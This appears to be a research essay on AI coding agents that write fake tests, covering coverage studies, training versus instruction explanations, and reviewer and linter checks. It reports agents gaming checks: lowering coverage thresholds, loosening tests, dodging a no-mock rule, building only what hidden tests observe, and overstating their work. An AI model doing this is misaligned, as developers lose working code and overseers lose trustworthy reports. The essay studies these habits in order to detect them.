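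The counts don't show what the mocks replaced. One of the paper's examples comes from MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects. The test replaces `mlflow.evaluate` with a mock, calls `mlflow.genai.evaluate`, and checks that the mock received one call. This is an ordinary use of a mock, since the test runs the real `mlflow.genai.evaluate` and replaces a function that it calls, though the similar names make the test look as if it mocks its own target. A count of mocks wouldn't distinguish it from a test that replaces `late_fee` and then asserts the value it has just supplied.

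Milanese and colleagues found no clear difference in mocking between the two groups of Java tests, with predicted rates below 1% for both in a typical project. They counted only mocks that a test creates in its own body, not those that a class declares for all its tests, so their rates are not comparable with the 36%.

### Whether the tests run the new code

Coverage is a more direct measure, because a fake test can't execute the code under test. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 Java and Python pull requests by agents. They measured how many of the newly added lines the existing tests ran, and whether the agent's own tests ran additional ones. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, agents' tests raised the coverage of new lines in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in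 22.5% of the Python ones.

The remaining pull requests aren't all full of fake tests, because a useful new test can leave coverage unchanged. For example, the behavioural test of `late_fee` already runs every line of the function, so the extra check that catches a fixed fee adds nothing to coverage. This explanation works better for Java, where existing tests already ran 61.5% of the new lines, than for Python, where they ran only 27.0% and the agents' tests mostly didn't run any more. Some of those Python tests may have been fake, while others may have been edits to old tests or tests of a different part of the program.

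Milanese and colleagues compared agent-supported pull requests with human ones, building and running 3,619 from 95 Java projects. Where a pull request changed both tests and production code, the tests ran an estimated 51.3% of the new lines in the agent-supported group and 48.1% in the human group. The true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points against the agents to 9 in their favour. Of the new lines that any test ran, the pull request's own tests ran 77.4% in the agent-supported group and 75.4% in the human group.

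This is the best available evidence that agents don't write fake tests far more often than people do. If they did, their tests should have run noticeably less of the new code. The evidence covers only changes that maintainers had already accepted, in Java projects that the researchers could build automatically. A few fake tests among many real ones would also barely reduce the amount of new code that the tests run.

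The agents did worse in pull requests that changed only tests. Their tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they reached, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. Only 11 projects had such pull requests from both groups, with 28 from agents and 35 from people, so the result needs confirming. The percentages also leave out any pull request containing only source-text tests, since it would reach no production class.

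### Which agents and dates the figures cover

| Study | Agents | Period | Languages | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code | January to July 2025 | many | no |
| Banik and colleagues | the same five | December 2024 to July 2025 | many | no |
| Jhanglani and colleagues | agents in AIDev | probably up to July 2025 | Python | yes |
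| Hora and Robbes | mostly Claude Code, also Copilot, Cursor and others | 2025 | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript | yes |
| Milanese and colleagues | mostly Codex, Copilot and Claude Code | January 2025 to April 2026 | Java | yes |
| Tabassum and colleagues | Kiro, Antigravity, Cursor and the bare model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 only | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript | no |

*All Smoke, No Alarm* appeared in June 2026, but its newest pull requests date from July 2025, so the 80.2% does not measure the models of late 2026. The Java comparison has the most recent data of the pull-request studies, with 40% of its agent-supported pull requests merged in March and April 2026. It also has the most favourable results for agents. That might mean agents have improved, but the studies also differ in language, unit and definition, so they can't establish a trend.

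Pull requests also leave out any tests that agents write while working and delete before they submit the change.

### What a direct count would need

A direct count would start with a classifier that recognises source-text tests. Searching for file reads wouldn't be enough, because the classifier would have to trace the text in an assertion back to its origin and check whether it is the project's own source code. It would also need a rule for cases where the text itself is what matters, such as the Aveloxis licence check.

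If source-text tests are rare, a classifier with a small error rate can still greatly overestimate how common they are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tests are source-text tests, and a classifier finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. It will flag 288 tests, 198 of them by mistake, and the estimate will be nearly three times the true number. To correct it, researchers would have to read a sample of the flagged tests, and a sample of the others to see what the classifier missed.

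The count also needs a human baseline, preferably from the same projects. People write source-text tests too, and some projects recommend them for certain purposes, so the rate for agents alone would not show whether agents are unusual. Human tests are getting harder to tell apart from agents' tests, because a programmer can paste in an agent's test without leaving any sign of its origin. Using tests written before coding agents came into use would avoid that problem, but it would mean comparing older code with newer code.

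Finally, the study has to cover current agents, and it should record which model each one used and what instructions it had. Banik and colleagues could compare products but could not isolate the prompts behind each pull request. A trial like *VibeCheck* can control both the model and the prompt, though its results are weaker evidence of what agents write in ordinary use.

Researchers could also skip the classifier, run each test separately and list those that execute no production code. The list would include tests of copied logic, tests of constants and source-text tests, and someone would have to sort it by hand. Much of this work may already be done for Java, because Milanese and colleagues recorded which lines each test method ran in their 3,619 pull requests, but they did not report how many tests ran no production code.

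## Why agents write such tests: training incentives or the task as set

There are two main explanations for why a coding agent would write `assert "0.05" in source` when it could have called `late_fee`. One is that companies train their models to get tests to pass, and reward them little or not at all for writing tests that would catch a later fault. The other is that the agent's instructions require a test for every change, but some changes are hard to test by running code, and searching the source is the quickest way to comply. Most of the evidence for either explanation concerns related behaviour, such as tests without assertions or tests that avoid the difficult parts of a program.

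### What training rewards

Language models first learn to predict text, including a great deal of public code. Developers then train many of them further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the company used this method on real coding tasks to train GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, to write code in a human style that suits pull requests, follow instructions precisely, and "iteratively run tests until passing results are achieved".

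Suppose a model in training changes `late_fee` and a test then fails. The model can make the next run pass by either correcting the function or loosening the test. If the score depends only on that run, training reinforces both habits, and the one that takes less work and fails less often will tend to become more common. A source-text test takes very little work and passes the first time, and the faults it misses may not appear until months after training has ended.

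OpenAI's sentence doesn't establish all of this, because it doesn't specify whose tests the model had to pass. If the graders wrote the tests and kept them out of the model's reach, a fake test would have brought the model neither reward nor penalty, since training of that kind scores only the code, not any tests the model wrote along the way. The weaker claim that training didn't penalise fake tests is therefore easier to defend. The attention to pull requests might also have encouraged the model to include test files, good or bad, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it judged what suits a pull request.

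Some measurements support the weaker version. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that scores an agent's fix by running the project's tests on it. The researchers gave four models a revised prompt that either encouraged or discouraged writing new test files, and compared the results with earlier runs. The new wording made agents start or stop writing test files on 36.8% to 93.2% of the issues, depending on the model. The number of issues solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A company's training reward that resembles this benchmark would barely depend on whether the agent writes tests, let alone on how good they are.

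(Many of those test files were closer to scratch paper than to tests that anyone would keep. They contained more statements that print a value than assertions.)

Some benchmarks do score tests on catching faults. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checks whether agents' tests fail on deliberately broken code, and reports that better models write fewer but more precise tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) has agents write test suites from a specification and gives each suite a mutation score. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5%, GPT-6 Astra 50.1%, and every other agent less than 40%. Yet all but two of the models scored between 88% and 96% on validity. Training that rewards passing tests and ignores missed faults would produce this pattern. But the pattern would also appear if catching faults is harder than writing a valid test, which it surely is.

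A benchmark becomes a training reward only if a company trains models on it. Luu wonders why AI companies haven't built training tasks that reward effective testing, since they train models on other things that are easy to measure, such as making programs run faster. He knows of papers that trained models to write tests, but he thinks they taught the small unit tests that most programmers write, which he considers a poor method. He infers from how badly the big companies' agents test that the companies have done little about testing. He may be right, but this inference isn't separate evidence of why the agents test badly.

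### Two developers' accounts

In *I Let an AI Agent Write 275 Tests*, Flores describes a single session in which an agent wrote 275 end-to-end tests, which run a whole program, not just one function. When he audited them, he found six "integrity failures". Some tests called a function and threw away the result. The agent had lowered a coverage threshold that it couldn't reach. It had also replaced real components with stand-ins, using a Go feature that selects which files go into a program, which got around a rule against mocking that it had set up earlier in the session. When a test failed, the agent sometimes made five or six rounds of changes, each leaving the tests a little more permissive.

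Flores explains this by Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He had set the target himself by telling the agent not to stop until average coverage reached 80%. He observed the lowered threshold and the discarded results, but he is conjecturing when he says the agent learned that a logging call looks like an assertion to a reviewer. His session fits both explanations, since a model trained to reach a passing state by any available route might behave like this, and so might any model told not to stop before 80%.

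The 80% coverage target may also explain why Flores got tests that run a function but ignore its result, rather than tests that search the source text. Only the first kind raises coverage, so an agent under pressure to raise it has no reason to write the second. If Flores had asked only for a test with each change, either kind would have met the request.

Armin blames training more directly. After his 35-hour trial of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he suspected that OpenAI rewards the model heavily for finishing long tasks and "presumably" does little to punish bad code. He adds that the reward is "probably" a mixture of completion rate, token efficiency (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write) and perhaps some simple measures of code complexity. He is inferring the reward from the model's output.

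Armin himself found Astra's tests hard to read, with several statements on a line and almost no spacing, like the throwaway commands the model runs while working. As a result, the two tests he prints used about 10% fewer tokens than the same tests after standard formatting. Both tests do execute the code under test. One pauses and resumes a function and checks its variables at each stage, and the other is the parser test described earlier. Armin's account makes it plausible that a habit from one kind of work can turn up in committed tests, where nobody wants it, but it is not evidence that Astra writes fake tests.

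### A test for every change

The second explanation is the instructions agents are given. Many projects keep standing instructions for coding agents in a file, often called AGENTS.md. Vaughan (2026), writing about Codex, says that people's default instinct is to include a line such as "write tests for every change". This is his impression, not a survey result, but it seems plausible.

"Every change" covers much more than functions like `late_fee`. It also covers styling, configuration, deployment scripts, and code that needs a browser, a database or a password that the agent doesn't have. Suppose the task is to show late fees in red on a customer's account page, and the agent does it by adding one line to `fees.css`. A fake test can then come about in four steps:

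1. The instructions require a test, so the agent can't both follow them and stop here.
2. A real test would open the page in a browser and check the colour of the fee. This takes a browser, a running copy of the site and a customer with an overdue balance.
3. The new line of `fees.css` is already in the model's context, the text it receives with each query, because the agent has just written it.
4. A test that looks for this line passes at once.

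```python
def test_late_fee_is_red():
    css = Path("fees.css").read_text()
    assert ".late-fee { color: red; }" in css
```

The agent has done what the instructions literally asked, and the harness reports one passing test. The test would still pass if another style rule turned the fee grey, or if the page never loaded `fees.css`. The Aveloxis rules on database queries show that people take the same shortcut.

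Security settings often prevent agents from running a real test. According to OpenAI, Codex turns off network access by default, both in the cloud and on the user's own machine, partly to keep out malicious instructions. Until the user turns it on, the agent can't query a remote database or download a missing browser.

Developers in online discussions complain that Claude falls back on plausible-looking but worthless tests when the code has to work with a stateful system, such as a database, and the real tests keep failing. Some say that agents mark failing tests as skipped instead of fixing them. Lyons, in *The Perils of Letting Coding Agents Write All of Your Tests*, finds that just telling an agent to write tests works well only for "straightforward utility functions". The account page, unlike `late_fee`, is not one of those. All of these reports are impressions from people's own work,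 and none includes a count.

Anand tells a humorous story in which his AGENTS.md told Codex, then running GPT-5, always to write tests before coding, so it spent five minutes writing tests for a proof of concept that didn't need any. When he added that proofs of concept should drop tests, Codex began deleting all the existing ones. Codex wrote no fake tests, but it followed the wording of a rule at the expense of its purpose. An agent that writes a source-text test to satisfy a rule about "every change" is doing much the same. The story fits the explanation that the task as set is to blame, but it also partly fits the training explanation, because OpenAI says it trained GPT-5-Codex to follow instructions precisely.

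In the SWE-bench runs, the prompt's wording had a large effect on whether agents wrote tests, but models also differed widely. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* reports that with the original prompt, which only recommends testing edge cases, GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file on 2.4% of the issues and MiniMax M2 on 98.6%. Both models got the same prompt, so it can't explain the gap. The type of task may matter too. Banik and colleagues found a lower share of strong checks in feature work than in bug fixes or testing tasks, which would make sense if tests are an afterthought in feature requests.

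### Poor tests of code that runs easily

Three sets of experiments suggest that agents often don't test well even when they can run everything, so the difficulty of running the code doesn't seem to be the only cause.

*SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) uses the term "lazy generation" for when agents test the simple methods, avoid complicated logic and stop early. In the paper's example, a user asks Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to write tests for the class `DefaultParser` and maximise coverage. The class interprets command-line options, so testing it shouldn't require a database or a browser. The agent reports that it has "generated and verified" the tests, but when the user asks about coverage, it says they reach about 42% of the lines and 31% of the branches.

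Gu and colleagues then measured the habit on 80 complex Java classes, each starting with no tests. Gemini CLI's tests covered an average of 43.8% of the branches after one round, and 70.2% when the researchers made it continue for eight rounds with the same kind of prompt. The model could evidently test much of what it had first left out, so inability can't be the main reason it stopped after one round.

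One possible reason is the prompt, which calls for maximum branch coverage but lists only a compiling project and passing tests under "success criteria". It also includes an instruction to repair or remove failing tests. An agent can meet those criteria with a few easy tests, so the result partly reflects the request as well as the model. Gu and colleagues also used small, cheap models. Their own system, which monitors coverage and controls whether the agent continues working, added 30.9 percentage points of branch coverage for Gemini CLI but only 5.9 for Claude Code. Low coverage shows what an agent left untested, but not whether any of its tests were fake.

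Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, came closer to separating the two explanations, because they kept the models and the task the same and varied only the instructions and the agent's access to a set of tests. They asked GitHub's Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive table as a reusable library in another web framework. Their 222 tests checked the table's behaviour by operating a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to these tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

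Without the researchers' tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. With them, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222, and in the other run the agent never used the tests. But in seven of the twelve runs, the agent wrote some of the table's behaviour directly into the demo page, leaving that part of the library unused or missing. The agents also wrote fewer tests of their own when they had the researchers' tests. Claude wrote none, compared with 10 or 11 test files per run without them.

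The models weren't retrained between these runs, so what an agent can check, and what it is told about those checks, evidently has a large effect on what it builds. But the request doesn't explain everything either. When told in the prompt that the tests were a development aid and not the goal, GPT-5.5 still moved behaviour into the demo in two of three runs, while Claude did so in none. Ma and colleagues quote some of the agents' plans, such as one to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". These suggest that the agents were working towards the tests, but don't show how they came to do so, and the researchers explicitly leave open whether training on test results is responsible.

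These agents had full internet access and could install whatever they liked, so they could have tried the table in a browser. None did in the six runs without the researchers' tests, which is some evidence against the idea that agents write poor tests because they can't run the code. Only one agent in those runs considered using a browser, and it decided that its unit tests "cover the logic". Its library failed 33 of the 222 tests.

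Luu's Zstd trials also used code that agents could compile and run. He compared 26 prompts, most of which named a testing or verification technique, and the agents mostly wrote their usual tests or used the technique superficially. When he asked for QuickCheck, a tool that checks general rules on many generated inputs, 63 of the 160 runs checked only one rule. Agents rarely did mutation testing when he asked for it. When he asked for fuzzing, which means feeding a program randomised inputs, most agents sent random bytes that the program rejected immediately. Only 10 of the 160 runs generated inputs with a realistic structure, and about half of those found real bugs.

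The prompt with no testing instructions produced correct programs more often than average, and telling agents to write tests first did worse. Luu warns against reading much into the exact ranking. Still, the trials suggest that naming a better technique isn't enough to get better tests. The agents may have lacked the skill to use the techniques well, or training may have given them habits that a short instruction couldn't change. The results don't show which.

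Luu's trials provide less evidence about source-text tests. The poor tests he describes are mostly weak, incorrect or irrelevant, and he doesn't describe searching the source as a habit of the agents. Under the second explanation, we would expect this for code that runs easily, but he wasn't counting source-text tests, so he could have left a few out.

### Copying older tests

Imitation alone may explain some of these tests. Models learn from public code, and people were writing pointless tests long before coding agents existed. Ruby programmers, for example, have long written tests that merely repeat a declaration, such as checking that a classroom has many students when a line in the program declares exactly that. Luu passes on a remark by the programmer Yossi Kreinin that software testing in general is in an atrocious state, so one should expect poor tests from a model that falls back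 on its training.

In a related conjecture, Banik and colleagues suggest that training on code completion rewards code with a plausible structure, with the right files, imports and function names, more than it rewards working out what a program should return. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically. Neither study tested its suggestion.

Willison (2026) says that agents also pick up the patterns of an existing test suite without any prompting, so he recommends starting from a clean suite. In a project that already has source-text tests, the same habit would lead agents to write more of them. An agent adding a test to Aveloxis, for example, would find many to copy and a shared set of tools for writing more.

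A model's tendency to imitate comes from training, but not from rewards. If a company changed its rewards, its model could still copy bad tests from neighbouring files unless the new rewards penalised those tests.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Both main explanations could be true at once. Training may incline a model towards the easiest way to pass, and the task may determine whether the easiest way is a test that only searches the source text. The two explanations lead to different predictions about `late_fee` as it stands, since a real test of it needs no set-up and is no longer than a fake one. If a model writes a test that searches the source even for `late_fee`, difficulty in running the code can't be the reason. If it writes such tests only when it can't run the code and must supply a test anyway, the request is the main cause, and a different request should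 stop it.

To find out, researchers could hold the model and harness fixed and vary the wording and whether the code can run. Suppose `late_fee` gets its rate from a database, and every run asks for the same change to the function. Half the runs have a working database and half have none. Half the agents receive the instruction "Add a test for every change". The rest receive "Add a test if you can run the changed code, and otherwise say what you couldn't test". The researchers then count the source-text tests, preferably without knowing which condition each came from. In their purest forms, the explanations predict these results:

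| Instruction | Database | If the request is the cause | If training is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| a test for every change | working | few | many |
| a test for every change | missing | many | many |
| a test only if the code can run | working | few | many |
| a test only if the code can run | missing | few | many |

The real figures would probably fall between the two columns. A large difference between the second row and the others would suggest that the request leads to such tests, while a high count in every row would suggest that the cause is the model.

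The researchers would also need to record what agents write instead, because a test that mocks the database connection would still run the real `late_fee`, but one that mocks `late_fee` itself would not.

Ma and colleagues' three runs per model and condition would be far too few. If 10% of runs produced a source-text test in one condition and 2% in another, the researchers would need about 140 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Luu's 160 runs per prompt would be enough, but 160 runs without a single source-text test would only show that the true rate is probably below about 2%. The experiment should also use many different functions and projects, because a result from `late_fee` alone might be peculiar to that function.

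A high count in every row would not show whether the habit came from rewards or from imitation. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning. AI companies could do this with their own models, and outsiders with any open model released in both versions.

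## The case for catching fake tests by reading them

Maintainers can look for fake tests without knowing why agents write them, and the easiest way is to read the test code. Most fake tests visibly lack a call to the code under test. A reader can notice this without a working build or a database, and without knowing the right late fee. A linter, which checks source code against rules without running it, can do part of this checking on every change.

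ploeh blog's *AI-generated tests as ceremony* (2026) argues that tests nobody reads tell us very little. Suppose a language model writes a program in machine code, which you can't read, and then a second program that seems to test the first. For all you know, the second program only simulates a test run and has no connection with the first. People who never inspect generated code are already in this position, according to the article. That is a little too strong, since you could break the first program and see whether the second reports a failure. But for a short test, reading is less work.

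### A procedure for the reviewer

A reviewer can take each test in three steps:

1. Find the call to the code under test. The test's name and its imports don't count. There has to be a line that runs the function, either in the test or in a helper that the test calls, and at that line the function's name has to refer to the real function and not a mock. If there is no such call, the test is fake, whatever its name.
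2. Follow the result of the call to an assertion. The result may be a return value, an error, or a change to a file or database. If no assertion depends on it, the test is weak.
3. Ask where the expected value came from.

The first step is quick in the source-text test of `late_fee`, because the test calls `Path`, `read_text` and `re.search`, none of which belongs to the product. The version that imports `late_fee` and passes it to `callable` takes slightly longer, because the reader has to notice that no parentheses follow the function's name. In the behavioural test, the call `late_fee(31, 200)` is right next to the 10.0 that the test compares its result with.

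The second step needs some care when a test contains an `if`. Bromley, in *The problem with your AI tests*, gives an example in which a test asks a payment service for a refund. If the refund succeeds, the test checks the amount, and if it fails, the test only checks that there is an error code. The same trick with `late_fee` looks like this:

```python
fee = late_fee(31, 200)
if fee:
    assert fee == 10.0
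else:
    assert fee == 0
```

This test calls the function, and both assertions depend on the result. But if somebody leaves a `return 0` at the top of the function, the test takes the second branch and passes. The reviewer therefore has to check, for each branch, whether a wrong result could pass.

The question in the third step comes from VirtusLab's *AI tests circularly test what code DOES not what it SHOULD do*. It is meant to catch tests like those Houston complained of, whose expected values come from the current code. VirtusLab points out that reviewers easily miss such tests because the assertion and the implementation agree. It recommends opening the original ticket next to the test file.

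Network Perspective's *Tests verify outcomes with explicit, simple oracles*, a written check for reviewers, adds that the oracle should be simpler than the production logic, and warns against tests that compute expected values by repeating the production algorithm. `assert late_fee(31, 200) == 200 * 0.05` is a mild case. It runs the real function and would catch an accidental division by 100. But if the library's rule was 6% and the agent took 0.05 from `fees.py`, both sides of the assertion would use the wrong rate and the test would pass.

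A reader can do the first two steps with only the code, but the third requires knowing what the code is for. Reading should therefore be better at catching fake tests than at catching well-built tests that check the wrong behaviour.

Existing advice for reviewers doesn't usually start with whether a test calls the code it is meant to test. *Writing Tests with AI*, a page in the documentation for the JavaScript test runner Vitest, lists other checks for AI-written tests: whether they assert something meaningful, whether they test behaviour or implementation, whether they run at all, and whether they cover real edge cases. Its example of a meaningless assertion creates a user and then checks only that the result is defined.

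Vitest's guidance doesn't mention tests that read source text, but many of them would fail its second question, which is whether the test would break if someone changed a function's internals and the function still returned the correct result. The source-text test of `late_fee` fails because it breaks when someone renames `days`. A test of a copied formula or of constants passes the second question because it never breaks, and the third because it runs without errors. Only the rather general question about meaningful assertions could catch it. Looking first for a call to the function under test would catch all of these.

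### The procedure as a static rule

Much of the first step is mechanical enough for a linter. This short Python function reads a test file, parses it and prints two kinds of warning:

```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

PRODUCT = {"fees"}    # the project's own modules

def check(test_file):
    tree = ast.parse(Path(test_file).read_text())

    imported = set()
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
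        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            imported |= {a.asname or a.name for a in node.names
                         if a.name in PRODUCT}
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.module in PRODUCT:
            imported |= {a.asname or a.name for a in node.names}

    for test in ast.walk(tree):
        if not (isinstance(test, ast.FunctionDef)
                and test.name.startswith("test")):
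            continue
        calls = [n for n in ast.walk(test) if isinstance(n, ast.Call)]

        for call in calls:
            name = ast.unparse(call.func)
            reads_file = name.endswith(("open", "read_text")) and any(
                f"{module}.py" in ast.unparse(call) for module in PRODUCT)
            if reads_file or name.endswith("getsource"):
                print(test.name, "reads source text")

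        if not any(ast.unparse(c.func).split(".")[0] in imported
                   for c in calls):
            print(test.name, "calls no product function")
```

The first loop collects every name that the test file imports from the product. The second prints "reads source text" for each test that opens a product file or calls `getsource`, and "calls no product function" for each test in which no call begins with an imported name. A test that parses `fees.py` into a syntax tree also gets the first warning if the test itself reads the file. In a larger project, the rule would look for paths inside the source directory instead of a list of file names.

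The table gives the result for the tests discussed so far and for two new ones.

| Test | "Reads source text" | "Calls no product function" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| searches the text of `fees.py` | yes | yes | yes |
| same, with `late_fee` imported and passed to `callable` | yes | yes | yes |
| tests a copy of the formula | no | yes | yes |
| compares constants | no | yes | yes |
| mocks `late_fee` and then calls the mock | no | no | no, misses a fake test |
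| good test that the runner skips | no | no | no, misses a fake test |
| good test whose name the runner doesn't match | no | no | no, misses a fake test |
| calls `late_fee` for show and reads the source through a helper | no | no | no, misses a weak test |
| good test that requests the account page through a web client | no | yes | no, false alarm |
| behavioural test | no | no | yes |

Even this crude rule looks for the origin of the text in an assertion, which the classifier that Banik and colleagues used does not.

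Several projects already have rules like this. *Testing Standards*, a JavaScript project's rulebook, forbids tests that read a source file and assert something about its text. In its bad example, a test opens `plan.cjs` and looks for the string "plan-1.1". In the good one, the test runs the command-line tool, parses the structured output and compares the ID of the first phase with "plan-1.1". The project wrote its own rule, `no-source-grep`, for the linter ESLint. It currently gives warnings, which are due to become errors once the project has cleaned up its older tests. *Testing Standards* also says that no automated rule catches every assertion that can't fail, and leaves the rest to code review.

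Sarj's *Rules*, a published index of 313 automatic checks, includes one for Python tests that pass or fail based on raw source text, and similar ones for TypeScript, shell scripts and infrastructure files. The advice in the TypeScript rule is to "parse or execute the artifact instead". Taken literally, that would allow the test that parses `fees.py` and looks for the constant 0.05 in the syntax tree, although it is just as fake as a test that searches the raw text. Another Sarj rule, *no-tautological-expect*, reports assertions whose outcome depends only on literal values, such as `assert True`, and a separate rule covers values that the test first stores in a variable.

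#### Tests that get past the rule

A helper function and one extra line are enough to avoid both warnings:

```python
def load(name):
    return (ROOT / f"{name}.py").read_text()

def test_late_fee():
    late_fee(31, 200)
    assert "0.05" in load("fees")
```

The rule examines only the body of the test, where `load("fees")` looks like any other call. The call to `late_fee` prevents the second warning. Strictly speaking, it also makes the test weak instead of fake, because the test fails if `late_fee` raises an error. A person following the procedure would still catch the test at the second step, because no assertion checks the fee.

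Villela (2026), in *test(scanner): catch source-shape assertions*, tried to close such gaps in NVIDIA's NemoClaw project, which already had a scanner for tests that check the "shape" of checked-in source files. He extended it to follow text that a helper returns, paths that a test passes as arguments, file reads nested inside other calls, and values parsed from a file. He also removed or rewrote the tests it flagged until it found none.

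Two automated reviewers still found gaps in the scanner. One noticed that it would miss a helper with a default path, so a test could call `load()` with no argument and read the source undetected. The other pointed out that the scanner stored helpers by name alone, so if two tests in a file each defined their own `loadSource`, it might examine the wrong one. "Zero detected cases" therefore didn't mean that the project had no such tests left. A rule that follows text through a program has to model much of the programming language, and each improvement makes the scanner harder to get right.

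#### False alarms

The web client in the table is a common source of false alarms. A test may call the product indirectly, through a client, a command line or an object that the test runner supplies, and the short rule doesn't count any of these as calls to the product. Teams can list the indirect routes they use, but an agent could then include one just to satisfy the rule.

Compilers, formatters and code generators cause a different problem. They work on source text, so a real test of one can look like a fake test that only reads the code. One of pytest's own tests passes two small functions through pytest's compile function, retrieves the source of the first with `inspect.getsource` and asserts that it contains "KeyError", which looks very much like `assert "0.05" in source`. The compile function is supposed to keep the source where `getsource` can find it, and the test fails if it doesn't.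 A formatter's test might likewise open `fees.py`, format it and check the spacing of the result. Both tests are real because the code being tested processes the text while the test runs.

How many false alarms a team should tolerate depends on what they cost. For automated code review, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an article from OpenAI, propose reporting a problem only when this sum is positive:

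P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The imaginary classifier from earlier flagged 288 tests and was right about 90 of them, or 31%. Suppose checking a warning takes two minutes, and each false alarm wastes another five on an unnecessary edit. Each warning then takes about 5.4 minutes on average, so warnings are worth having only if catching a source-text test saves more than about 17 minutes. Catching one that would let a bug into production probably saves more than that, but catching one that merely clutters the test suite may not.

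A rule with too many false alarms for everyday use might still help in training. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks during training because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. But a model that loses reward whenever this particular rule prints a warning could learn to add a helper and a call to it just to avoid the warning.

### When the text itself is the point

Some checks have good reason to read source files because their requirements are about what the files contain, like the check for licence headers in Aveloxis. Dart (2022), the programming language project, has a test that uses `grep` to search its test directory for the description of each linter rule. The test fails if it finds a match, because copies of the descriptions in tests make the linter's messages harder to change later.

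Restrictions on imports are another common case. *Konsist is so helpful in a world where AI just won't*, a forum post, shows a test written with Konsist, a library that checks the structure of Kotlin code. The test fails if any file containing a class imports from `java.io`, because the project must use a different file library. The poster uses Konsist because AI tools don't follow the rules in AGENTS.md. ArchUnitTS does similar work for TypeScript. Its checks run inside an ordinary test suite and report problems such as circular dependencies between modules.

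Teachers may also need to check how a student got the result. If the exercise is to add up a list of late fees with a loop, a student who writes `return sum(fees)` gets the right total without practising loops, so testing the result can't show whether the student did the exercise. Wellesley College's *optimism*, a Python testing library for introductory courses, lets the teacher check both. `checkReturnValue` runs the function and compares the result, and `checkCodeContains(optimism.Loop())` looks for a loop in the function's syntax tree. The second check would accept a loop that never runs, so the first is still useful.

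Tests of generated files are a borderline case. If a script builds `fees.py` from a table of rates, a test can run the script and compare its output with the committed file. The test reads source text only to confirm that someone regenerated the file after the table last changed, and it doesn't show that the fees are right.

Reading the source is the right way to test a claim when the text alone settles it, as it does in these cases but not in fake tests. The text settles a claim if no file could pass the search and still break the requirement. "Every file has a licence header" meets this condition, provided that the search looks in the right place. But a file could contain the text expected for "a payment more than 30 days late incurs a 5% fee" and still break that requirement, for example if the function returns 0 on its first line.

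Whether a test like this is sound depends on how broad the claim is. The Konsist test is sound for the claim that no file containing a class imports `java.io`. It doesn't establish that the program never uses `java.io`, because Kotlin code can refer to `java.io.File` by its full name without an import, and the test skips files that contain only functions. The Aveloxis advice on confirming that one function calls another has the same problem.

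#### Ban them, move them or label them

Some checks legitimately read source code, which makes it harder to forbid the practice altogether. *Testing Standards* comes close to a complete ban. It requires programmers to delete source-text tests, rather than skip them or comment them out, and to add a behavioural replacement in the same pull request. A comment containing `allow-test-rule` can exempt a test temporarily, but only with a tracking issue and a deadline. This strictness makes sense where agents write the tests, because an agent can add an exemption as easily as an assertion.

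A project still needs its licence and import checks. NemoClaw moved some of them out of the tests and into separate code, and the tests for that code call its functions and check what they return. Villela moved a check for forbidden imports in the project's messaging code to a script that enforces the boundaries between parts of the program. The script's tests create temporary files with a forbidden import and confirm that the script reports them. Similarly, he had a validator read the workflow files, which set what GitHub runs on each change. The tests run the validator on the real file and on deliberately faulty versions.

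Labelling source checks is less work. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* recommends letting agents suppress a linter warning in the code when they judge that it doesn't apply, because reviewers can then see the exceptions. For numerical limits, such as maximum function length, it describes letting agents raise the limit slightly, so that the warning returns if the function keeps growing. A source check could similarly have a label that states its claim, such as `# text check: every file has a licence header`. A reviewer could compare the label with the dividing rule in a few seconds, and a label like "checks the late fee" would show that a text check was being used to test behaviour.

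If a project already runs a linter, checks that read source code are better placed there than in the tests. The count of passing tests then includes only tests meant to run code, and the rule against reading source in tests needs few exceptions. Agents still see the warnings as long as the harness runs the linter along with the tests. Labels suit a small project with two or three such checks, but they only help if someone reads them. Banning the checks without providing another place for them would discard useful ones and might encourage agents to hide them in helpers.

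### How well reviewers do

No published study appears to have measured how often people or models recognise a fake test when they read one. The best evidence on models that review code concerns bugs in general.

Trębacz and colleagues describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. Earlier attempts at automated review mostly gave the model only the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), sometimes with a little surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further.

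The rest of the repository can matter when checking for fake tests. A reviewer who sees only a diff adding `assert "0.05" in load("fees")` can't tell whether `load` runs something or opens a file, or whether a shared set-up file has replaced `late_fee` with a mock. But OpenAI reports the effect of repository access and code execution together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reading more and how much from running the code. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reviewing only the diff than it is for relying on reading alone.

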